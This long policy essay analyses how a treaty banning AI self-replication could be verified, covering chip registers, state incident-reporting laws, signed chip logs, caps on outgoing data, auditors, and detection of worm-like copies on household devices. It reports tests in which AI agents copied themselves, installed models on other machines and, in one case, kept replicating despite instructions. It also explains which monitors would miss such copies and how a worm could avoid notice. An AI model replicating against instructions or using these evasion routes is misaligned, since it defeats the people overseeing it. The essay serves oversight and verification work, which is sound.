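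New chips would be easier to count than old ones. Scher estimates, speculatively, that about three factories make the main processors for all AI chips, and inspectors could record everything that leaves them. Two or three companies make most of the special memory the chips need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a public database of how much memory, advanced processor capacity and packaging the leading designers use. If a designer bought enough memory for a million chips but declared 800,000, inspectors could investigate the gap of 200,000. China's own chip industry would be harder to watch, because much of the evidence would come from Chinese companies and officials, and China has a stake in what inspectors conclude.

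The old stock will also shrink as a share of the total. World AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and at that pace the chips sold before 2026 would provide only a ninth of it by the end of 2027. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips. This is especially true for replication, because a hidden chip can run a copy no matter how many declared chips there are. Hidden chips would stop being a problem only as they wore out, which takes several years.

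### What the missing chips could run

The 660,000 H100-equivalents correspond to about 466,000 physical chips, since some of the smuggled chips are faster than an H100. Epoch AI's range is 211,000 to just under 1.1 million chips. The table assumes that each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, as an H100 does, and holds at most one copy.

| Model | Chips per copy | Copies on 466,000 chips | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
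| 27 billion parameters, 16 bits | 1 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.1 million |
| 122 billion, 16 bits | 4 | about 117,000 | 53,000 to 270,000 |
| 5 trillion, 4 bits | 32 | about 14,600 | 6,600 to 34,000 |
| 5 trillion, 16 bits | 125 | about 3,700 | 1,700 to 8,700 |

These figures describe capacity. Whoever bought the smuggled chips presumably wanted them for ordinary AI work and would not want a replicator running on them. Smuggled chips could also be declared. Selling them is legal inside China, so the Chinese government could tell owners to register them without admitting that anyone had broken Chinese law. The United States would have to promise not to use the register to punish the buyers, and it would be hard to get that through Congress.

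Even a very accurate count of chips would leave room for a violation. If inspectors could account for 99.9 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 20,000 could run thousands of copies of a mid-sized model. Inspectors can use chip accounting to detect a large hidden computing project, but not to rule out that somebody is running a replicator.

### Reports the law already requires

Governments could build on existing law for incident declarations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control of a model and theft of its weights, if either causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them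 to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Replication is not a separate category, so a copy that escaped and ran for a week without causing harm might never be reported.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, so it covers much the same incidents, but it shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It does not list replication separately either. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is broadly similar and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. It is less clear whether Illinois would require a report of an escape that hurt nobody, though an auditor might find one.

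The European Union's rules come closest to what a replication treaty would need. Its AI Act mentions models "making copies of themselves" among the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so replication alone does not qualify. But the code of practice that accompanies the Act requires signatories to assess the risk of loss of control and to report certain security breaches within five days, including a model's exfiltration of its own weights. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

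All these laws target large developers. The American states' rules generally start at 10²⁶ training operations, a hundred times the level at which the draft treaty would ban training. The imagined 27-billion-parameter model, at 4.9 × 10²⁴, would fall below both the American and the European thresholds. Most of the models that have copied themselves in published tests are that size or smaller. None of these laws requires a report from a person who downloads such a model and loses control of it, or from the owner of the machine where the copy turns up.

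California's law does have one feature worth copying. Large developers must regularly send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internally used models to the state, and the law's definition of that risk includes a model evading its developer's control. These reports cover models the public has never seen, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. Under a treaty, governments would also have to share such reports with each other.

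### What a cheat would leave out

An obvious objection is that a government or company planning to break the ban would simply leave the important items off its lists.

Defenders of the biological protocol answered the same objection by arguing that leaving something out of a declaration is itself a breach. That is true only if declaring is a legal duty, and for it to help, outsiders would still need some way to find what was left out.

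Epoch AI has estimated the power and computing capacity of 96 large data centres from satellite images, permits and other public information, with no right to enter any of them. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds sites partly through company announcements, news reports and social media posts, which is easier than finding a site that a government wants to hide. But an H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, by Scher's comparison, so a secret site with 50,000 of them would draw as much power as a fair-sized town. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

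Large omissions also involve more people. Suppose each person who knows about one has a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), compared with 3 per cent if three people know. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but in a country that imprisons informants they probably all stay silent for the same reason. The draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families to make reporting more likely.

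Finding an omission is of little use if no one is allowed to investigate it. The first draft would let a majority of a 15-member council order an inspection at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. In the revised version, the council starts with only the United States and China, approves challenge inspections, and makes decisions by consensus. On that wording, either country could block an inspection of its own territory, which would protect the two governments most able to hide a large site.

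The reply is much weaker for the other lists. A model is a file, so satellite images and customs data would not reveal that one had been left off a list. An undeclared replication experiment may need only one rented server. The draft treaty would not require the owner of a single chip to declare it at all.

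## What could inspectors learn inside a data centre?

If a government declares a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, inspectors can go there and count them. Verifying a replication ban also requires knowing what the chips are doing, which is much harder to find out. Inspectors would need to know which models are running, whether an AI system started any of the copies, and whether a human approved those copies.

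Two long reports cover most of the methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China might check each other's AI projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months. A copy of a mid-sized model needs only one chip, so some of these six methods apply to replication better than others.

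Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions. Did the declared work happen as declared? Did it follow the rules? Did the declared chips do anything else? Are there other chips that nobody declared? A violator would exploit whichever question inspectors answer worst, so the system is only about as good as its weakest part. Inspectors inside a declared data centre can work on the first three questions.

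### What a visitor can see

Scher and Thiergart think visits could begin immediately. International inspectors would count the chips and set up security cameras to make sure none left the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors could compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the register, rather than check every chip. If 1 per cent of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one false entry.

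Inspectors could roughly check the total number of chips against the site's electricity use. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need up to about 125 megawatts, plus cooling. If the site regularly used 250 megawatts, inspectors would have good reason to look for undeclared machines. Low use would be weaker evidence that there are none, because chips may be idle.

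The cabling shows what the site could be used for. Training a large model requires fast links among thousands of chips, while running one for customers requires them only within small groups of chips. Inspectors can also see where cables leave the building, and would want to put a monitor there. Baker and colleagues suggest visits during construction too, like those the IAEA makes at nuclear plants, to confirm that the plans show every room.

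Inspectors could not identify a model from any of this. An unauthorised copy can run on the same type of server as the authorised copy beside it, with the same power and cables. In the Soviet institutes, inspectors who saw an aerosol chamber or a milling machine at least had reason to ask what it was for. In a data centre, the evidence of who ordered a copy is in the operator's records, so inspectors would need to read those records and confirm that they were complete.

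### A hundred visits to a thousand sites

Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 declared sites, five of which are violating it, and inspectors visit 100 sites chosen at random each year. The chance that they miss all five in a given year is (900 × 899 × 898 × 897 × 896) ÷ (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996), or about 59 per cent, so they have about a 41 per cent chance of visiting at least one. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, they would have to visit about 370 sites a year.

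Inspectors could visit a violating site and miss the violation. If they recognise it in only 30 per cent of the violating sites they enter, their chance of catching at least one violator falls to about 14 per cent (1 − 0.97⁵). Over five years, with a new random selection of sites each year, they would have a 93 per cent chance of visiting a violator but only a 53 per cent chance of catching one. The five-year figures assume that the same five sites stay in violation throughout and that each visit is an independent chance.

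The 30 per cent figure is only an illustration. For replication, the true figure could be close to zero if inspectors relied only on what they could see. A visit shows the state of a site on one day. If a copy ran for a week in March, an inspector visiting in June would see no trace of it. Inspectors could learn about it only from records, and most of the technical proposals are ways of producing records that both sides can trust.

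### Locating chips from a distance

The simplest such record is each chip's location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips, to prevent smuggling to China. The draft allows inspections, statements by companies, or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November 2026 the Senate was considering adding this bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence act, with a final text expected in December.

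A signal-based check, or ping, measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Readings from several servers narrow the area further. The method need not reveal more than a chip's general location, which Scher and Thiergart count as an advantage, but it requires a secret key inside the chip that nobody can extract.

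Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington compared five categories of methods for checking where AI chips are. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only pings and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists video inspection as relatively established, whereas CSET found it insufficiently secure. The same paper suggests using export controls to test methods that a later AI agreement could adopt.

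The chip industry has questioned whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's own staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster is the only source for the claim.

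*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version of the bill passed by a House committee in March allows "periodic" site audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the criticism is sound, because owners can prepare a site for an audit they know is coming. A treaty with the same wording would have the same weakness.

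Knowing a chip's location helps verify a replication ban only indirectly. It keeps the register accurate, so inspectors know which machines to examine, but a chip at its declared location can still run any model.

### Security features inside the chip

Some AI chips already have features that could be used to record what they run. One is secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could keep a signed log of each job, recording which model and code produced which output. Baker and colleagues call these records workload certificates and say that a limited version already exists as open-source software. If the logs were complete, inspectors could check every model start-up against a signed approval, which would give more direct evidence about replication than any other proposal.

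Confidential Computing, a related feature, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data and see only the result. An inspector could use it to test whether a model can replicate itself, without seeing the model's weights or revealing the test questions to the company.

The same features might stop a stolen copy from running on an ordinary machine. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting the weights so that only chips with these features could decrypt them. Encryption would protect only models whose developers had never published the weights. Baker and colleagues also think chip features and network monitors might be precise enough to enforce rules even on small deployments of frontier models, but they doubt that their other methods would be.

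A stronger version would make chips stop working unless their licence was regularly renewed. That would enforce the treaty as well as verify it, but whoever issued the licences could disable another country's chips. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to agree before anyone withholds a licence. Alternatively, a country could issue licences for its own chips while inspectors watched.

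Confidential Computing hardware is not ready for use between rival governments. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world's stock is now several times larger.

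Mathematical proofs could reduce the need to trust the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that a given response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, put the overhead at 70 to 95 times the computing needed to generate the response. If inspectors asked for proof of one randomly chosen response in a thousand, the operator's computing would rise by roughly 7 to 10 per cent, which a large company could afford. The proof would establish which model produced a response, but would not rule out other copies of the model running elsewhere or on the same machines.

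### Monitors on cables and power lines

Engineers can attach separate monitoring devices to existing chips and design them for security alone. A network tap records a sample of the data passing between servers or chips, and analysts compare the sample with the declared work. To see all the traffic between chips, engineers would have to redesign networking hardware that sits right next to the chip or in the same package.

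In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart were fairly optimistic about a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and save snapshots of the chip's memory. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The following year, Baker and colleagues still listed the taps and the analysis of their data as open research problems.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the simpler arrangement of monitoring only the connection between a data centre's computers and the outside world. A fingerprint of the traffic would commit the operator to one record of it, because any altered version the operator later handed over would not match the fingerprint.

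A treaty could also limit outgoing data at that connection. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text, but it would be too slow for the chips to join a larger training run. They think this would require physical access and only minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors would not have to see any code. They also suggest preventing model weights from leaving the data centre and then monitoring the data centre closely, because otherwise nobody can monitor every copy of a model.

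A limit on outgoing data could be strict because text takes up so little space. Suppose a data centre produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, and a device caps outgoing data at 4 megabytes a second. The table shows the shortest time it would take to copy a set of weights out of the data centre under that cap.

| Weights | Size | If nothing else is sent | If customers' text takes up nine-tenths of the limit |
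|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 56 minutes | 9.4 hours |
| 5 trillion, 4 bits | 2,500 GB | 7.2 days | 72 days |
| 5 trillion, 16 bits | 10,000 GB | 29 days | 289 days |

For the largest models, the cap gives an operator days or weeks to notice a transfer that would otherwise take hours. It gives much less time for mid-sized models, but many of those are already public, so they can be copied from elsewhere.

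The cap also would not stop an agent from installing a different model elsewhere, as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did in Palisade Research's test. Only the text of their commands had to leave the data centre, and that text looks like any other output. To detect these commands, inspectors would need software that reads the traffic. Baker and colleagues note that tapping the traffic is useful only if the data are unencrypted or the operator shares the key. Customers would rightly worry about the privacy of their conversations.

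Other sensors would measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips had done and check whether the declared work accounted for it. The main difficulty is the margin of error. If inspectors can account for 99 per cent of the work of 100,000 chips, the remaining 1 per cent equals the work of 1,000 chips, which could run 31 copies of a 5-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, or 1,000 copies of a 27-billion-parameter one. Greater precision might require millions of sensors, one on every chip. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

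Power readings may also help to identify the type of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) measured the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, periods of training were hidden in what the operator had declared as serving customers. This is a realistic test for a treaty that limits training, but it is less relevant to replication, because a forbidden copy does the same sort of inference as a lawful one and its power use would not show who had approved it.

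### Running the work again

Inspectors could also check an operator's records by repeating some of the work. The operator would store the model's inputs and outputs and declare which model file produced the outputs. Inspectors would choose records at random, run the declared file on the recorded inputs, and check whether the outputs roughly matched. An exact match is not always possible, because the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware.

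Inspectors would need computers that neither side could secretly control. In Baker and colleagues' design, the inspectors supply and operate the chips, while the inspected country guards the surrounding room. Its guards limit what data can leave and search people on their way out, and the room may need a metal lining to block radio signals. Scher and Thiergart call such shared facilities "a tall order". The checks would need relatively little computing, since repeating 1 per cent of the work takes roughly 1 per cent as much computing as the original.

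A large data centre could easily store the records of prompts and outputs. A million tokens a second comes to about 126,000 gigabytes of output a year, and the prompts might add several times as much. Confidentiality would be a greater difficulty, because the records would contain customers' private conversations and companies' secrets.

Sampling works well against widespread falsification. If 1,000 of a million records were false, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one record were false, the chance would be 0.3 per cent. Re-running the sampled work also cannot reveal work that the operator never recorded, so inspectors would also need traffic fingerprints or power readings.

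Once inspectors trust the records, they can search them for commands that agents issued to start copies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests having an AI system screen code, experiment logs and documents and report only findings relevant to the treaty, so that human inspectors never see the rest. It acknowledges that outsiders would have to confirm that the screening took place every time and that the system was competent and hard to manipulate. An AI system could screen agents' logs in the same way, matching each copying command with a signed approval.

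The table compares what the methods would show about three different violations.

| Method | The weights of a large closed model leave the site | An agent at the site installs another model elsewhere | An agent starts an unapproved copy at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Signed logs from chips | Possibly; encryption may keep the copy from running | The agent's commands, if the logs include its output | The start-up, if the logs are complete |
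| Cap on outgoing data | Makes the transfer slower and easier to notice | Nothing | Nothing |
| Recording outside traffic | An unusual volume of data | The commands, if software can read the traffic | Nothing |
| Power sensors | Nothing | Nothing | Only copying on a large scale |
| Re-running a sample | Nothing directly | The commands, if they are in the sample | The command, if it is in the sample |

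Most entries in the second and third columns depend on records of what agents wrote, so inspectors who monitored only hardware would miss much of the conduct the treaty was supposed to forbid.

### What the signatures depend on

Chip logs, location checks and human approvals would all use digital signatures, which are only as reliable as the mathematics behind them. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

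If somebody could forge the signatures on a treaty's approvals, a false approval would look the same as a real one. Negotiators would be wise to require the newer signature standards from the start and to plan for replacing them. An operator can update the software that signs approvals fairly easily, but may be unable to update a chip if the manufacturer built the signing method into the hardware. Each government should also keep its own dated copy of the records, so that a forger would have to change every copy to alter an old approval.

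### Staff, auditors and whistleblowers

Methods that rely on people need much less research. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, and rate whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. Under their proposal, employees could confidentially read the parts of their employer's declaration they were able to judge. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, so a company could not easily stop a worried employee from speaking to an inspector. The programme could offer anonymity and financial rewards.

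A large AI project has many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the staff who build and maintain data centres. But those people worked on developing a model. Starting a forbidden copy of a finished model may take one engineer, or no human at all, so there may be no witness to report it. Automation could also leave fewer people who know what a company is doing. Baker and colleagues mention training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, though developers could remove that training.

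Inspectors can learn things from interviews that staff did not intend to disclose, as when technical staff at Koltsovo contradicted their superiors about smallpox. In a data centre, inspectors could interview engineers separately and ask each one who is allowed to start a copy of an AI agent, who holds the signing key, and what happened the last time an agent exceeded its limit. Limiting the questions to an agreed list of subjects would protect unrelated secrets.

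A resident auditor could notice changes more easily than a visiting inspector. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that the treaty's authorities keep full-time auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. Such an auditor could see whether engineers read approval requests or simply accepted them all, which signed records alone would not show. This seems particularly useful under a negligence rule. The auditor would also learn a lot about the company's unreleased work, and many governments would suspect a foreign auditor of spying.

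### Agents built to obey a treaty

Developers might also build compliance into the agents. *Treaty-Following AI*, which focuses on agents that states deploy, proposes agents that generally follow instructions but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. Such an agent would refuse to copy itself without valid approval, whoever gave the order.

Scher and Thiergart thought something similar was probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. In the Shanghai experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 kept copying itself despite the restriction in its instructions, which is a reason for caution, although nobody had trained it to follow a treaty. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the agent in use was the version they had tested, which again requires trustworthy logs. Treaty-following agents would be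 a useful precaution, but they could not replace inspection.

### Protecting weights and methods

The biological weapons protocol failed largely because of concerns about protecting secrets, and AI companies have at least as much to protect as drug companies did then. Anyone who copies an AI model's weights has the product itself, whereas visitors to a drug company's plant can't take the plant with them.

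Weights are nevertheless easier to protect than they first appear, because inspectors rarely need to see them. Under managed access, a company could cover screens, escort visitors and let an agreed program examine the model on a sealed computer. The program would confirm that the file's fingerprint matched the declaration, run a replication test, and print "pass" or "fail". Ten thousand of these results contain at most 1,250 bytes. The 5-trillion-parameter model, stored at 4 bits per parameter, is two billion times larger, so the results could not leak the weights.

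Methods are harder to protect. An employee could describe a new training method in a few sentences, and an auditor who heard the description could not be made to forget it. A competitor could also learn where to invest from the amount of computing used for each stage of training. Limiting how much data leaves a room does little to protect secrets this small.

### METR at Anthropic

Even a cooperative host may have information it cannot make public. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information could help malicious actors or, like details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, outsiders would see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

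METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Studying this one question at one company took the equivalent of about half a year's work for one person.

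METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

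In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but regretted the loss of the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He suggested that Congress ask to see the full report. Readers without access to it have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The arrangement did protect METR's independence in two ways. METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions. The draft biological protocol would not have given visitors that right when a host refused them access. METR could also disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought those models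 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Under a treaty, however, a rival government would see only the conclusions. China would have little reason to accept an American non-profit's word about an American company, and the United States would have little reason to trust a Chinese evaluator in Beijing. An international team could include experts from both countries, but then each government would have to show the other's experts the kind of evidence that Anthropic would not let competitors see.

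Evidence about replication may be easier to share. Anthropic was protecting information about how it improves its models, whereas an inspector checking for copies needs start-up logs, approvals and traffic records. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives this some support. It examined a subject much closer to replication, the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside the companies' control. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the companies had volunteered, and nobody was trying to establish whether they had broken a treaty.

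### Military computing

Armed forces would be less willing than companies to admit inspectors. A government might open commercial data centres to inspectors but not military ones, and the military ones are where it would be most likely to develop a self-replicating AI as a weapon.

Managed access could narrow the exemption. Inspectors might stay out of the computer halls and check only the chips delivered to the site, its power supply and the cables leaving it. If the armed forces said that a research network had no outside connection, inspectors could trace the cables to confirm it without seeing any of the research. This would give them some assurance that a replicator could not spread over a network, but it would not show whether anyone was developing one or whether it could leave on portable storage.

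A site with outside connections would need a permanent monitor, and its owners would fear that it was also spying on them. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, public design, scan the devices and take a random sample apart. The host could also physically limit what each device transmitted. These precautions are reasonable, but a military commander would need confidence in every device on the network. A foreign-approved device attached permanently to a classified network would be much more intrusive than the occasional visits that the United States rejected in 2001.

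## Could copies outside declared data centres be found?

Inspectors can use these methods only in places they know about. A small open-weight model can run on a rented server, an office computer or a household device, and no treaty register would list most of those machines.

The chance of finding a copy depends on who looks after the machine it runs on. A cloud company bills for its servers and watches for abuse, and an office may have IT security staff. The owner of a home television box would usually notice only that video had started to stutter.

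### Two million television boxes

Criminals already control very large numbers of household devices through botnets, which are networks of infected machines. One called Kimwolf had more than two million devices at its peak, mostly off-brand Android television boxes and cheap routers, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's study. It reports that the researchers calculated what an AI worm could do with a network of that size. If each group of 15 devices ran one copy of a model, as the 15 boxes in the experiment did, two million devices would run about 133,000 copies. Together the copies would produce 80,000 tokens a second, reportedly equal to the output of some 40 H100 chips.

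The reported total of 80,000 tokens a second is higher than the experiment supports. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second, 133,000 copies would produce about 52,000 tokens a second, equal to 26 H100s using the same conversion. Each copy would have to run about 50% faster to reach 80,000. On either figure, four or five standard eight-chip servers could do the work of the whole fleet.

A fleet like this would therefore be weak for its size. Each copy would write about 34,000 tokens a day, too few for much hacking or research. But under a treaty that forbids unauthorised copies, the fleet would amount to 133,000 violations spread over perhaps a million homes or more, whereas the same output from one building would be a single case.

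Even 133,000 copies is probably an overestimate. Many cheap routers have much less memory than the boxes in the experiment. Those boxes also shared a local network, while infected boxes are mostly in different homes. If each of the 15 handovers took an extra 50 milliseconds over the internet, a copy would slow down by nearly a quarter.

Unreliable devices would be a bigger handicap. A group that loses one of its 15 boxes stops working until another takes over, so 华尔街见闻's suggestion that unplugging one box would not disturb the network at all is true only of the fleet as a whole. If each box is online 95 per cent of the time, all 15 are online together only 46 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁵). The worm would have to keep boxes in reserve, leaving fewer to run copies.

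### Fifty days to 100,000 copies

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies on such devices to double in days. If it doubles every three days, one copy becomes 1,024 in 30 days and 100,000 in about 50. On day 30, the worm would still occupy less than 1 per cent of a Kimwolf-sized fleet. It would be easiest to stop in that first month, when it would also be hardest to notice.

The table applies this rate to delays in existing and proposed agreements and laws.

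| Delay | Length | Growth in the number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an inspection ordered under the first draft superintelligence treaty | 24 hours | 1.3 times |
| Minimum notice and longest wait for entry under the Chemical Weapons Convention | 5 days | 3.2 times |
| Notice of a transparency visit under the draft biological protocol | 14 days | 25 times |
| Deadline for most incident reports in California | 15 days | 32 times |
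| Updating the chip register in the draft superintelligence treaty | 90 days | Over a billion times, so the worm would run out of devices first |

A challenge inspection could be quick enough for a worm this slow. But inspectors need an address, and governments would have no list of the homes involved. In any home they did enter, inspectors would find a television box that its owner had bought in good faith.

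On better hardware, even 24 hours could be too long. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator in which Palisade Research applied the success rates and copying times it had measured to an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Anthropic's Opus produced 13,000 replicas within 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The chemical weapons inspectorate's Executive Council has 12 hours just to decide whether to stop a challenge inspection. Real targets would run out and defenders would react, so the simulation is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

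### How anyone would notice

Network traffic is the most obvious sign of a copy, because a model is a much larger file than ordinary malware. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. 华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic's researchers suggested an internet provider could similarly spot a household television box that suddenly began moving gigabytes of data.

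That signal is weaker for small models. High-quality video uses roughly 7 gigabytes an hour, so downloading a 26-billion-parameter model, compressed to 13 gigabytes, uses about as much data as watching two hours of television. If the model is split across 15 television boxes, each box's share is less than a gigabyte. Uploads are more revealing than downloads, because a television box has little reason to upload gigabytes or to exchange data all day with 14 boxes in other homes.

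However, Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm could download its weights again from a public site instead of uploading them from one victim to another. This would reduce the unusual traffic between victims, but the site's operator could notice thousands of television boxes requesting the same file. The operator could also block them, so a worm that depended on the site would have a single point of failure.

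Security companies and researchers also run decoy machines, called honeypots. These look like ordinary vulnerable devices but have no real users, so almost any attempt to log in or install software on one is worth investigating. If there are 1,000 decoys among 10 million vulnerable devices, and a worm picks its targets at random, it has an even chance of hitting a decoy by the time it has tried about 6,900 devices. If each copy occupies 15 devices, that is about 460 copies, which a worm that doubles every three days would reach in just under 27 days.

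Decoys could plausibly detect a worm in its first month, before most of its growth, if the worm does not recognise them and someone reads the alarm promptly. Ordinary malware attacks decoys all the time, so an analyst would have to notice that this intruder was installing a language model. That should be fairly clear from the files if the decoy had kept them.

Rented servers are easier to police than homes because somebody has to pay for them. If a suitable chip costs $1.50 an hour, a thousand copies using one chip each would cost $36,000 a day. The copies would need an income, a sponsor or stolen accounts. Cloud companies can check a customer's identity and payment card, and some of these checks stopped the models in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests. The checks work less well against a thief using a real customer's account, though that customer will eventually see the bill.

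Offices are somewhere in between. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, expected replication to look much less frightening in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. His argument doesn't apply to homes, which usually have no monitoring.

Governments also have national technical means, their own ways of watching other countries from outside. Satellites are useless here because infecting a television box causes no change visible from orbit and barely affects a home's electricity use. Intercepted communications are more promising, since an intelligence agency that already watches criminal forums or foreign military hackers might learn of a release before it happened. But the agency might hesitate to warn other countries, because the warning could reveal whom it was listening to.

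All these methods are better at finding many copies than a single one. In the AI worm study of June 2026, different replicas retried machines that had resisted earlier attempts, according to the researchers quoted by Clark. This helps a worm spread, but it also gives defenders more failed break-ins to notice. A single copy that stays on one rented server, pays its bill and attacks nobody gives defenders almost no evidence to detect.

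### Emotet, from 2014 to 2021

Emotet shows how long governments can take to stop known malware. Security researchers identified it in 2014, when it was a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later turned it into a service that installed other criminals' malware on infected computers. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million computers infected with Emotet between April 2020 and January 2021.

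German police opened their investigation in August 2018. On 27 January 2021 Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced that authorities in the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, Britain, the United States, Canada and Ukraine had taken control of the network. The police had found the servers that sent Emotet its commands, and had redirected infected computers to servers of their own. They then used that connection to distribute an update that removed the program in April.

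| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From first identification to takedown | About six and a half years |
| From the start of the German investigation to takedown | 29 months |
| From takedown to removal from infected computers | Three months |
| From takedown to Emotet's return | Ten months |

Investigators noticed Emotet quickly, but they spent years mapping its servers, identifying suspects and arranging for several countries to act at the same moment, because operators who lose one server can move to another. The botnet reappeared in November 2021 with the help of a different criminal network. Governments can move faster in an emergency, but they would have to move far faster than this, because a worm that doubled every three days would fill a Kimwolf-sized fleet in 51 days.

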